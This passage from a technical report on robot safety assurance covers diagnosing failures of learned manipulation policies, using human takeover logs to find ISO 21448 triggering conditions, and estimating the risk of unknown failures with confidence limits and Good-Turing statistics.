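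Three policies learned pairs such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back, and were then tested with the objects swapped. The scoring gave separate points for the right object, the right skill and a completed task. On swapped pairs, w²VLA scored 91.7 percent, π0.5 38.2 percent and an earlier model called OTTER 30.6 percent. The two weaker policies usually chose the right object but repeated the skill they had learned with it. Scoring the object and skill separately therefore located the weakness fairly well without any inspection of the network's internals.

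The separate parts also helped explain other failures. With extra objects on the table, w²VLA interacted correctly with its target in 66.7 percent of trials, down from 100 percent. The heatmaps still marked the right object, so the problem was probably the movement rather than object recognition.

Moving the camera in simulation cut w²VLA's success from 88.6 to 9.8 percent and π0.5's from 96.9 to 72.0. Tsagkas and colleagues attribute w²VLA's drop to the heatmap, which gives positions in the image. The action network learns to turn an image position into a hand movement, and that relation changes when the camera moves. The w²VLA figures also depend on exact object positions from the simulator, because the vision-language model could not recognise some simulated objects. A policy built from separate parts can therefore be easier to diagnose than an end-to-end one but much less robust.

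Larger systems with separate parts allow a simpler kind of diagnosis, stage by stage. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, studied a robot with a planner that chooses subtasks and a VLA that carries them out. The VLA succeeded in 80 percent of single tasks in simulation, but the whole system completed only 19 of 100 long ones. (Some of that gap is simple multiplication, since seven subtasks at 80 percent each would all succeed only 21 percent of the time without retries.)

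Each of the 81 failures was labelled by the earliest error that the robot did not correct within three new plans. That error was in planning in 17 failures, in driving to a suitable position in 21, and in handling the object in 43. All three reviewers agreed on 26 of 30 sampled cases, so the labels are reasonably reliable.

They then repaired each stage without changing the VLA. They gave the planner example videos and a searchable memory of earlier images, and used other software to correct the positions of the base and the hand. Success rose to 47 percent. In new scenes, it rose from 18 to 49 percent, and on a real robot it rose from 5 to 13 of 20 trials.

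The remaining failures included dropped objects and collisions. These may be more dangerous than the failures the repairs removed, because a robot that parks in the wrong place never picks up the glass and so cannot drop it. A higher success rate can therefore come with more hazardous behaviour.

The study also didn't establish which part of the VLA's network caused the failures under "handling the object", which made up more than half of the original failures. Xiaomi Robotics 1, an end-to-end VLA, completed 45 percent of the tasks in the new scenes, so separate parts aren't necessary for this level of success.

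### Does a safety argument need the location?

One objection to these methods is that they explain benchmark failures, many of which are harmless, such as missed grasps. An explanation may also apply to only one network, as the differences between VLA-Adapter and π0.5 show.

The first problem is fairly easy to fix for influence functions. Developers can give a run a score of −1 when the robot drops or hits something, instead of whenever it fails the task. The ranking would then show which demonstrations make drops or collisions more likely. The bookshelf test came close to this, since many of its failures made a book fall. The second problem is harder, because developers may have to repeat the search after every retraining.

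Developers may also not need to look inside the policy. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that ISO 21448 ties hazards to the behaviour of the whole vehicle, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima define an element as one or more hardware parts and software units. Developers could therefore treat the entire network as one element. Its output insufficiency would be a wrong action chunk, and they could state its performance insufficiency as "when the instruction names an unusual object for the scene, the policy takes the usual one in about nine trials out of ten." They could use that statement to restrict the ODD, add a check or set a target for retraining, without knowing which layer is at fault.

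This is enough for many decisions, but one set of failures can fit several descriptions. "Fails when a book is on top" and "fails when a book is on top and the background is white" both fit the bookshelf failures, but only the first implies that the policy will also fail when the shelf is in front of a blue wall. Testers can separate the two by changing the background, provided they think of it. Internal methods are most useful when they lead testers to a comparison that nobody had thought of.

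Developers can settle whether they have located a weakness correctly by predicting what a repair will do and then trying it. Before changing anything, they write down which part they think is at fault, which change should help, and which failures should disappear or remain. They then make the change and test it on new cases. If Tsagkas and colleagues are right about the heatmap, expressing the object's position in the robot's own 3D coordinates should restore most of the 79 points lost to camera changes. The same change should not help a robot that has only learned to pick up bottles to pick up a mug.

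| Source | Suspected weakness | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Zhang | Wording shifts the instruction features | Separate text model, new action network | 46.8 to 70.9% on unseen paraphrases |
| Agia and colleagues | Too many sliding demonstrations | Select demonstrations and retrain | 0 to 84–88% with the altered bin |
| *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* | Planning, base position and hand position | A separate aid for each stage | 18 to 49% in new scenes |
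| Tsagkas and colleagues | Object position tied to the camera image | 3D coordinates | Not tested |
| Jiang and colleagues | Instruction has too little control over object choice | None proposed | Not tested |

The first three rows are good evidence that a diagnosis can lead to a working repair, but weaker evidence that the repair needed an internal diagnosis. In the earlier experiments by Fei and colleagues and with RoboMD, retraining on difficult cases also repaired policies without locating anything inside the network. The missing experiment would give two teams the same failures and budget, let only one look inside the policy, and compare how often each repaired robot drops or hits something in new cases.

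### What a location adds to each view

Dividing a policy into separate parts helps most when developers list triggers in advance. A developer who knew that w²VLA locates objects on the camera image could have listed "camera moved" before the first test, much as Conrad and Schildbach derived sliding on ice from a linear tyre model. For a single network, the training records are still the best source for such a list, because feature replacement and influence functions both need a failure to analyse.

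These methods are therefore a natural addition to testing. If a search produces 200 failed runs and the methods trace 150 of them to the same demonstrations, developers can investigate those 150 as one weakness.

Limits on speed, force and reach work even if nobody can locate the weakness inside the policy. The location does matter for a monitor that shares parts with the policy. *SAFE*, for example, predicts failures from the policy's own features, so if the network confuses drain cleaner with water, the monitor may receive the same confused features. A separate camera model that checks whether the label on the bottle in the gripper matches the request would be less likely to repeat the mistake.

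## What do human takeovers show about triggering conditions?

In a takeover, a human operator takes control from the policy because they think the robot needs help. Suppose an operator supervising the kitchen robot from the earlier examples takes over on 40 of 1,000 trips. Those 40 situations arose during operation, without anyone having to imagine or simulate them, and some may contain triggering conditions that nobody has listed.

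Supporters of all three views can use takeover records. Developers who list triggers in advance can add new entries, since field experience is one of the sources for Clause 7. Developers who search for triggers by testing get records of failures in the customer's building. For developers who limit harm, the takeover is itself a protection, and ISO includes "handing over authority" among its measures for improving SOTIF.

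As Reichenbächer and colleagues describe it, Clause 13 of the standard requires developers to define a monitoring process before release and run it during operation. On-board monitoring can capture events such as unexpected driver takeovers. If these reveal a new triggering condition, the developers may have to reassess the risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains why this clause matters. If a large share of the danger comes from very many rare triggers, finding enough of them before release may cost too much. Robot makers could adopt the process almost unchanged. The standard also covers remote operation, which is useful to them because people often supervise robots remotely.

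### What a useful record holds

| Record | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Images, joint readings and commands from the seconds before | The trigger comes before the takeover |
| Exact instruction | One changed word can make a policy fail |
| Object, its weight and the surface | Cameras don't measure weight or friction |
| Robot's serial number, temperatures and last calibration | The cause may be a fault |
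| Operator's reason | A takeover to save time can look like one to prevent a drop |
| What the policy would have done next | It may have been about to correct itself |
| The same data from runs without a takeover | The condition may be just as common in those |

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, the study of 96 robots, gives a rough idea of how many seconds to keep. Its software uses up to three seconds of a failed run to find successful runs that resemble it. It leaves out the last third of a second because the task may already have failed by then. Slow errors need a longer record, which is practical to store. A typical run in the study takes about 0.45 megabytes per time step, so ten seconds at 30 steps a second would take about 135 megabytes.

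Systems built for training often keep less data than a hazard analyst would want. In the early stage of the 96-robot study, when operators still took over, the software stored only successful runs, so it lost the takeovers that came too late. It also stopped querying the policy while a person was in control, so it did not record what the policy would have done next. Both choices make sense for training.

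### From a log to a triggering condition

The analyst first sorts the takeovers by cause, because some have nothing to do with the policy. During a run of almost eight hours, the 96 robots had 30 fault incidents. Nineteen began with a computing or network fault, nine with a hardware fault, and two with a robot that wasn't ready. A takeover caused by a network failure is not evidence of a triggering condition. The analyst should also separate takeovers that prevented an error from those that only saved time.

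Next, the analyst groups similar cases. This works well if failures are concentrated, as they were in a simulated task in *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The policy succeeded in 86 percent of runs, and a quarter of the starting positions accounted for 95 percent of its failures. *Mulligan* also used a vision-language model to label the stage at which real runs failed. Its labels matched a person's on 12 of 19 runs and were at most one stage off on 18, which is good enough for a rough sort.

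A condition may be common among takeovers only because it is common on all trips. Suppose the floor was wet in 30 of the kitchen robot's 40 takeovers. If it was also wet on 750 of the 1,000 trips, the takeover rate was 4 percent on both wet and dry floors. If it was wet on only 100 trips, the rate was 30 percent on wet floors and about 1 percent on dry ones.

Software can do some of the filtering for large logs. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a statistical model of known triggers that flags the driving scenes it explains poorly, which left about 3 percent of the scenes for experts to examine. When the experts added traffic density to the model as a new trigger, the number of flagged scenes fell by about a quarter. Looking for such a drop is a useful check on any proposed trigger, since a real one should explain some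 previously unexplained cases.

The best robot example is a task in which an arm seats a rope in two clips. Ankile and colleagues first tested eight possible explanations for its failures, all written down beforehand, and none predicted failure consistently. They later analysed all the earlier runs with a recorded starting position. How sharply the rope had to bend at the first clip was associated with success without help, success at the first clip, the amount of human control and the time people needed to do the task by remote control. The success rate was 17.6 percent for the straightest paths and 2.5 percent for the sharpest.

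In ISO's terms, the sharp bend is still only a potential triggering condition, because nobody changed the bend while keeping everything else the same. People also took longer on sharp bends, so the task may be harder there for any controller. If so, the bend could still be a trigger, but more training might not help much, whereas moving the clips would help.

To confirm a suspected trigger, the tester runs the policy on hardware with and without it, as for failures found by search. The policy now has to continue past the point where the operator stepped in, so the tester needs another way to prevent damage, such as replacing a glass bottle with a plastic one. Both sets of trials should be run in the same session, because other changes in the laboratory can affect the results. Ankile and colleagues cite a policy that went from 13 successes in 20 trials to none in eight, from identical starting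 positions, after an unrelated change to the laboratory.

The recreated run also has to start early enough. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv et al., 2025) describes an alarm based on how far a run has departed from the demonstrations. When the alarm goes off, the robot goes back to where it was when this distance was last at most a fifth of its current value. The rule is used to let the robot try again, but it could also help a tester choose where to start the recreated run.

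### Takeovers as training data

The main recent studies of takeovers were designed to improve policies, so their numbers don't measure what a hazard analyst would want to know.

ARMADA lets operators supervise several robots by alerting them only when a run seems to be failing. Yu and colleagues tested it on four real-world tasks, such as hanging up a mug and folding a towel, and retrained the policies twice on the collected data. The takeover rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, an earlier method in which a person watches all the time. ARMADA needed more takeovers than Sirius in the first round, so its rate had further to fall. The success rate rose more than four times as much as with Sirius, which is better evidence that the policies improved. Neither figure shows how many takeovers prevented something dangerous.

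In the *Mulligan* experiments, an operator placed the objects, watched the policy and corrected it when necessary. Later episodes often started from positions where the policy had failed before. Across three real tasks, the operator and robot together completed 98 percent of 1,009 episodes. This rate is a poor measure of the policy alone: of the 799 episodes in the training data that began under the policy's control, it finished only 120 without a correction.

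Ankile and colleagues also report the share of time steps under human control, both raw and divided by the policy's failure rate in separate trials without help. The table applies this calculation to their counts for the fourth round of a task in which the arm puts a nut on a peg.

| Measure | Random starting positions | *Mulligan* |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps under human control | 20% | 21% |
| Failure rate without help | 51% | 38% |
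| Failure-adjusted share | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The raw shares are almost the same, although one policy failed much less often than the other. The adjusted share is higher for *Mulligan*, as expected if its episodes started from harder positions. But the adjusted share also rises if the operator keeps control for longer each time, so it doesn't directly measure how difficult the positions were.

The 96-robot study used takeovers only to prepare its policies. In the main stage, operators reset the scene, watched for danger and labelled each run a success or a failure, but did not correct the robots' actions. The success rate for packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent. The study shows a fleet can improve without takeovers. But a hazard analyst would need to distinguish dangerous failures from harmless ones, and the study's labels don't separate them.

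### Why the takeover rate is a poor measure of danger

Let p be the probability that a run would become hazardous without help. Let m be the share of those runs in which the operator steps in, and f the share of all other runs in which the operator steps in anyway. The takeover rate is

R = m · p + f · (1 − p).

If 2 percent of runs are hazardous (p = 0.02) and operators interrupt 80 percent of those (m = 0.8) and 5 percent of the harmless ones (f = 0.05), the takeover rate is 6.5 percent, and three quarters of the takeovers interrupt harmless runs. If the operators then come to trust the robot more, and m falls to 0.6 and f to 0.02, the rate drops to about 3.2 percent, even though the policy is just as dangerous and the operators miss twice as many hazardous runs.

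Ankile and colleagues cite early takeovers as one reason to measure success separately. Operators step in before a mistake becomes irreversible, so they interrupt some runs that would have succeeded. They interrupt other runs for convenience, for example because the robot is slow and the shift is about to end.

Operators cannot take over in time to prevent fast failures. A dropped bottle reaches the floor in about half a second, before most people could take control. A log of takeovers will therefore contain many slow failures, such as an arm drifting towards the wrong shelf, and few sudden drops. It will also omit failures that operators don't notice, such as a hairline crack in a glass that the robot delivers on time.

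Staffing also affects the log. If one person supervises three robots and two need help at once, one robot has to wait, and its run may end before anyone takes over. In the early stage of the 96-robot study, larger fleets eventually stopped improving the policies on two tasks and made them worse on a third. The paper suggests that limited capacity for human monitoring may be why.

If an alarm calls the operator, the takeover log will omit failures the alarm misses and include false alarms. On the mug task, ARMADA's alarm missed about 22 percent of failed runs and went off in about 18 percent of successful ones. When the arm poured marbles into a bowl, the figures were about 2 and 9 percent. Differences in takeovers between the two tasks would therefore partly reflect the alarm's accuracy. The alarm also tends to go off when the robot spends unusually long on a step, so slow but harmless runs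 would be overrepresented in the log. Yu and colleagues recalibrated the threshold in every round, which makes even the rates for a single task harder to compare over time.

Self-driving cars had the same problem. California required companies that tested them on public roads to report disengagements, which are much like takeovers, and people used the reports to rank the companies. But a company could rank well by testing on quiet roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking the wheel. The reports were more useful for the individual incidents they described than for ranking companies.

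### When the takeover is the hazard

A remote operator may lose the connection just when the machine needs guidance. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, discuss an automated car that calls a remote operator to guide it through roadworks outside its ODD. If the link degrades there, the operator can't control the car properly, and the automated system isn't designed to drive there either. The car could hit a worker or brake so hard that someone runs into it. They propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can stop at minimal risk without the operator. For the kitchen robot, the same rule would allow remote control on a flat floor if the robot can put down the bottle and stand still by itself, but forbid it on stairs if the robot can't stop safely there by itself.

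The operator may also be worse at the task than the policy. In the 96-robot study, six people using remote control completed about 72 percent of trials on a phone-charging task and 75 percent on the packing task, while the final policies completed 97.5 and 98.3 percent. The people did each task from start to finish, so these figures don't measure how well they would rescue a failing run. Still, a takeover can replace a reliable controller with a less reliable one, so developers should record what happens after a takeover as carefully as what happened before it.

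### Finding out what would have happened

The most informative remedy is to let the policy continue in simulation from the moment of the takeover. Waymo has done this for its self-driving cars, but none of the robot studies above reports doing it. The software reconstructs the scene from the last images and joint readings, then runs the policy as if nobody had intervened. Suppose that, in simulation, the 40 kitchen takeovers lead to 10 drops, 12 harmless failures and 18 successful deliveries. The developers would then count 10 hazardous runs instead of 40 in their risk estimate, plus any the operator missed.

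Weight and friction are the least certain parts of the reconstruction, because the images don't show them. The software should repeat each run with a range of plausible values. If the bottle falls at a friction coefficient of 0.2 but not at 0.4, the tester has a suspected trigger to check on hardware. The simulated images may also differ enough from the real ones to change the policy's actions. To check this, the tester can keep the real policy running during the takeover, without letting it move the robot, and compare its first action chunk with the simulated one. If the two chunks differ, the simulation is a poor guide to that takeover.

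Other remedies take less effort. When the objects are cheap and nobody is nearby, developers can measure failures directly by running the policy without any help, as Ankile and colleagues did from 50 new starting positions after each round. They also hid from the operator which policy was running, so expectations couldn't influence the decision to step in. To find silent failures, someone can inspect a random sample of runs without takeovers, including the glasses the robot delivered. If developers save the alarm's score and threshold for every run, they can later work out which takeovers a different threshold would have caused.

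### Using takeovers without relying on them

Developers can use takeovers to find triggers missing from the list they made in advance. They can also use the complete log to measure how often each condition occurs in a particular building, which is P(T) in the earlier risk formula and can't be measured in laboratory tests. The log is a poor source for P(B | T), the probability of hazardous behaviour given the trigger, because the operator prevents some of that behaviour and also interrupts runs that would have been harmless.

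Developers who search for triggering conditions by testing can use each takeover as the starting point for a group of trials. They can restart the policy from the situation just before the takeover, vary the floor, the load and the wording of the instruction, and find out which change matters. They still need other searches, because a takeover log contains only conditions that have already occurred and that an operator noticed or an alarm detected.

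Developers who rely on takeovers to limit harm have to account for what a takeover depends on, such as a working connection, an available operator and enough time to act. There may not be enough time when a humanoid is losing its balance, because a fall can become unavoidable before a person notices and takes control. A search found no published takeover records for walking robots. Their developers would probably learn more by recording every fall and stumble in the same detail whether or not anyone took over.

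## How much of the unknown unsafe area can be measured?

Developers can estimate how likely a robot is to encounter an undiscovered dangerous scenario, even though they can't count how many such scenarios exist. ISO 21448 requires something close to this. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, Clause 11 requires developers to demonstrate "with sufficient confidence" that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets their acceptance criteria.

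The three views suggest different points to stop looking. Developers who list triggers could stop when they have tested every combination on the list, and those who search could stop when new kinds of failure rarely turn up. Those who limit harm could stop when the limits have held often enough.

### Counting combinations

Suppose the kitchen robot's developers list eight factors, such as the floor, the bottle's weight and the light, and choose four levels for each (dry, damp, wet and oily for the floor). That makes 4⁸ = 65,536 cases. At five minutes a run, one robot would need about seven and a half months of continuous work to try each case once.

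Pairwise testing covers only combinations of two factors' levels. Eight factors with four levels each form 28 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, or 448 in total. Each run sets all eight factors and so covers 28 combinations, so at least 16 runs are needed. Because some combinations repeat across runs, software usually generates a set of about 30 runs, which takes two and a half hours of robot time.

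This is enough if every failure needs at most two factors and a bad pair makes the robot fail every time. But learned policies often fail only some of the time. If a pair causes failure in 40 percent of runs, the chance of missing it is 60 percent with one run and 0.6 percent with ten. The developers should therefore repeat each of the 30 tests about ten times.

Contact can also make the outcome depend on three factors at once, here friction, mass and acceleration. With the earlier grip of 10 newtons per finger, a gripper can support a load of 10 newtons at a friction coefficient of 0.5, but only 8 newtons at 0.4. The load is the bottle's mass times the sum of gravitational acceleration and the arm's upward acceleration.

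| Mass | Friction | Upward acceleration | Load | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 kg | 0.4 | 0 | 6.9 N | 8 N | Holds |
| 0.7 kg | 0.5 | 2 m/s² | 8.3 N | 10 N | Holds |
| 0.5 kg | 0.4 | 2 m/s² | 5.9 N | 8 N | Holds |
| 0.7 kg | 0.4 | 2 m/s² | 8.3 N | 8 N | Slips |

The bottle slips only when it is heavier, more slippery and lifted quickly. Eight factors have 3,584 such triples of levels, and 30 runs can cover at most 1,680 of them. A sensible compromise is to cover all pairs, and to cover triples only among factors that act through the same contact. For four such factors, 64 well-chosen runs cover every triple.

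Full coverage still doesn't give a failure rate. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) criticises combinatorial tests for ignoring how often each case occurs in use. In Wiesbrock's example, a classifier recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 percent accuracy, and one with the opposite mix measures 86 percent. With the actual proportions of cats and dogs in Germany, the accuracy would be 90.7 percent. A pairwise test with a wet floor in a quarter of its runs has the same problem if the customer's floor is wet on one trip in 50.

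### What ten successes prove

Ten successes in ten trials sound convincing, but they leave room for a high failure rate. If a robot fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others, the chance of ten successes is (1 − p)¹⁰. The 95 percent confidence limit is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

*SOLO* reports ten successes in ten trials on six of its seven terrains. A robot that fails in 26 percent of trials would still have a one in 20 chance of succeeding in all ten, so the true failure rate on any one of those six terrains could still be about a quarter.

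After n trials without a failure, ISO's formula for test length gives an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 3/n, which is 3 percent after 100 trials and 0.1 percent after 3,000. If the developers run the 30 pairwise tests ten times each and all 300 runs succeed, they can put the failure rate over the whole test mix below 1 percent. But a pair of levels that appeared in only one of the 30 tests was run just ten times, so the limit for that pair is again 26 percent.

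The limit also depends on the chosen confidence level. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 doesn't require a particular level and uses 67 percent in its example. At that level, ten successes would put the limit at about 10 percent. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimate that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After n trials with k failures, the estimated rate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), or about 8 percent for ten successes. This estimate is an average over the plausible rates, so a developer shouldn't quote it as an upper limit.

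One failure makes the test much longer. In an example for self-driving cars from Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), one mishap raises the distance needed for 95 percent confidence to 403 million miles, and a second raises it to 535 million. Showing with the same confidence that a robot's failure rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 trials with no failures, 470 with one or 630 with two.

The developers must decide before testing how many failures to allow. Betschinske and colleagues warn that extending an ordinary significance test after a failure gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. If the developers plan 300 trials, get one failure and then continue to 470, a robot with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent passes nearly 8 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

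All of these figures are valid only if the trials are independent. Ten crossings of the same wet tile in one afternoon provide a lot of evidence about that tile but little about wet floors in general.

### The chance that the next failure is new

Once developers have collected many failures, they can use the number of repeats to estimate how much they have missed. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose 200 failures of the kitchen robot fall into 60 kinds, and 30 of those kinds appeared only once. Take one failure out at random. The other 199 include its kind unless it was one of the 30 that appeared once. The next failure is in much the same position as the one taken out, so the chance that it is of a new kind is about

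f₁ / n = 30 / 200 = 15%,

where f₁ is the number of kinds that appeared once and n is the number of failures.

If the 200 failures came from 10,000 trips, the chance that the next trip produces a new kind of failure is 30/10,000, or 0.3 percent. If the developers fix all 60 kinds perfectly and nothing else changes, the failure rate falls from 2 percent to about 0.3 percent, the lowest rate they can reach using only the failures they have.

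The estimate gives the share of future failures that will be of kinds not yet seen, but the number of those kinds could still be ten or ten thousand. It also gives a missed grasp the same weight as a fall onto a child. Applying it only to hazardous failures would make it more useful for safety, but would leave fewer failures to base the estimate on.

Developers who recalculate the estimate every evening and stop at the first low value will tend to stop on a lucky evening. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this with an upper limit that stays valid however often the developers check it. The proof uses an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind is below some value u. After each run, the gambler's money is multiplied by

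1 + λ(u − x),

where x is 1 if the run produced a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. If the true chance is u or more, the bet is at best fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 20. When the money does reach 20 dollars, the developers can reject u with 95 percent confidence. With u = 0.01 and λ = 1, this takes about 300 runs without a new kind, the same as the earlier rule of 3/n. One new kind would wipe out 99 percent of the money, so the full method spreads the stake over many bet sizes and starting times.

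Li and colleagues tested the method on 5,001 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures fell into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 percent. When a language model did most of the labelling, people had to check only 896 sessions, but the test needed 8,943 sessions in all. If every session is a physical trial on a robot, the extra trials outweigh the saved labelling.

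### When the estimate breaks down

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the policy and its conditions of use stay the same, and that the developers sort failures consistently. Retraining breaks the first assumption because it can remove old kinds of failure and create new ones. A softer gripper can do the same if it stops bottles from slipping but folds under a heavy pan. If the robot moves to a site with glass tables, its camera may misjudge them, and the developers could not have predicted this from the 200 earlier failures.

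The estimate depends on how finely the developers sort failures, even when nothing physical changes. If they use only the labels "drop", "fall" and "collision", each label will soon have several examples and the estimate will be zero. If they describe every failure in full detail, each one will be unique and the estimate will be 100 percent.

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) used motion data from wearable sensors to measure the share of use that falls in situations with fewer than five recorded examples. When they divided situations finely by activity, tilt and intensity of movement, the share was about 95 percent, even though every activity had examples. A figure like this depends partly on the chosen categories.

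Li and colleagues suggest the more useful rule of counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. A bottle slipping because of condensation and one slipping because of oil are then the same kind of failure if one change to the grip controller handles both. Developers should write the rule down before sorting failures, since they may be tempted to merge kinds when a deadline approaches.

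The failures must also come from ordinary use or from a representative sample of it. A takeover log over-represents slow failures that operators notice, and an adversarial search often finds the same weakness repeatedly. Li and colleagues' method can correct for a mix of test conditions that differs from ordinary use if the developers know how much it differs. If the floor is wet in half of the tests but on only 2 percent of trips, each new kind of failure found on a wet floor counts as 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each one found on a dry floor as 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. Weighting cannot correct for a condition that the tests never include.

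### Too many rare triggers to find

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, argues that testing may reach a limit because the world contains too many rare triggers to find one by one. Koopman compares two self-driving cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles, or about 1,000 times in a billion miles of testing. The last row of the table applies the Good-Turing formula to these numbers.

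| | Few triggers | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of kinds found in testing | Nearly all | 1% |
| Result of fixing every kind found | Almost no surprises left | One surprise per 1.01 million miles |
| Chance that the next surprise is new | Almost 0% | 99% |

The two cars' records look the same until someone sorts their surprises into kinds. Sorting failures the same way lets a robot maker find out whether a heavy tail is a problem at the current failure rate. The kitchen robot, at 15 percent, is much closer to the car with few triggers. But its position gets worse with each round of fixes, because the common kinds of failure disappear first. After the 60 fixes, another 10,000 trips would produce only about 30 failures, nearly all of kinds the developers had not seen before.

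Koopman assumes in his example that each fix removes exactly one kind of surprise. Some fixes remove more. For example, demonstrations under blue light also helped Majumdar and colleagues' robot under other colours. Other fixes do nothing, and in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. Koopman also notes there that a rare case can consist entirely of ordinary things. For example, a car has to respond differently to a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign than to a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole.

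One way to reduce the number of cases is to narrow the ODD. If the customer guarantees a dry floor and constant light, the eight factors become six, and the 65,536 cases fall to 4,096. This removes both rare and common triggers that involve the floor or the light, but it requires someone to notice a spill and stop the robot.

Developers can also search for failures adaptively. DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses safety, explains in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that random testing may use almost all its runs on safe cases. Adaptive search finds failures sooner, but Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) recognise in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that finding failures and estimating their probability are separate problems. Developers can do both by weighting the results as described above. Many parameters matter in a kitchen, and Betschinske and colleagues consider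 it hard to choose a suitable mix of tests in such cases.

The remaining reply is to limit the harm. Koopman recommends pairing an untrusted "doer", such as a learned policy, with a simple "checker" that is entirely responsible for safety. Developers then need to count only the kinds of event that make the checker fail and, as argued earlier, there should be fewer of these. However, a checker that has to detect people can itself have a heavy tail of rare failures, since people vary in shape and may be partly hidden. In a later essay, Koopman points to remote assistants as the car industry's way of handling rare cases. But the vehicle has to detect that it needs help, and learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

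### Looking for factors missing from the list

Statistical models can point to a trigger that nobody listed, such as traffic density in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*. Experts examined 62 of the scenes that the study's model of lidar errors explained poorly, and found a possible new trigger in 33 of them. Adding traffic density to the model reduced the number of poorly explained scenes, but adding vehicle activity (whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving) raised it by 29 percent. Adding city driving reduced it by 4 percent, but the experts called this inconclusive because the data held 863 records from cities and 199,645 from motorways. The method can suggest a rare trigger from a few scenes, but it needs many labelled examples to confirm one, and it can't show that the list of triggers is complete.

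Wiesbrock's method starts from the ODD instead. The developers of an automatic train state how often each property of its surroundings occurs and how these properties depend on each other, for example that fewer pedestrians are out on rainy days. An algorithm calculates the probability of every combination from these statements, and testers draw test cases according to those probabilities. By Wiesbrock's formula for the number of tests, testers need about 3,100 runs to distinguish a system that fails in 0.5 percent of cases from one that fails in 1 percent, with a 5 percent risk of error either way. A system with a failure rate of 0.5 percent would pass the shorter test of 300 runs without a failure only 22 percent of the time.

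If the model leaves out a factor, the tests drawn from it will too. Wiesbrock's method therefore measures the risk from untested combinations of known factors, while the lidar method looks for unknown factors. A robot maker could use both, but it would need to record every run in the way described for takeovers, include the policy version, and separate drops and collisions from harmless failures. It would also need to know how often each condition occurs in customers' buildings and which conditions occur together, such as full bottles and wet floors at mealtimes. Few robot makers are likely to have this data.

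Reichenbächer and colleagues argue that for cars, only customers' own vehicles can supply representative data, though storage, transmission and privacy limit how much can be collected. Privacy is likely to restrict collection more in a kitchen than on a road. Rare conditions also take a long time to record. If a condition occurs on one trip in 1,000, the fleet needs about 3,000 trips for a 95 percent chance of meeting it at least once, and about 30,000 to collect 30 examples.

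### What survives a policy update

Most robot makers will retrain their policies long before they have 30,000 trips. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small software changes can alter behaviour so much that earlier results no longer represent it. But *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* says that repeating a full road-testing programme for every update is unaffordable. Developers therefore have to work out which evidence each change affects.

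| Change | Evidence that mostly survives | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | How often floors are wet or bottles full, and the physical limits of the grip | Failure rates and the Good-Turing estimate |
| New gripper | How often each floor and instruction occurs | Grip limits, failure rates when handling objects, and the Good-Turing estimate |
| New site | Failure rates under conditions that the old site shared | How often each condition occurs, and the Good-Turing estimate |
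| New way of sorting failures | All recorded runs | Only the count of each kind |

Even the first row needs some care, because a retrained policy that takes a different route may cross the wet part of the floor more often.

Developers can reuse some of the old failure rate if they can limit how much the update changed. The new policy can fail only where the old one failed or where the two have different outcomes, so

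new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of runs with a different outcome.

Suppose 3,000 clean trips put the old policy's rate below 0.1 percent, and 3,000 paired simulations with identical starting conditions all have the same outcome for both policies. The new policy's rate is then below 0.2 percent. The trips and the simulations each give a limit with 95 percent confidence, so the combined confidence is at least 90 percent. This method saves real trips only by replacing them with simulated ones, so the result is only as reliable as the simulator, and simulators are least accurate for friction and contact.

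Car makers can also replay recorded sensor data through new software, which Betschinske and colleagues describe as common practice when the hardware stays the same. Replay works less well for a robot arm because once the new policy moves the gripper differently, the recorded images no longer show what the camera would see. It can still serve as a quick check of the first action chunk.

After each update, developers run a regression test set of every known trigger to check whether an old failure has returned. For the kitchen robot, 60 triggers with 30 runs each make 1,800 runs. A trigger that causes no failure in 30 runs has a failure rate below about 10 percent, so the set will catch a failure that has become frequent again but may miss a rare one. Developers can do more runs for triggers that could injure someone.

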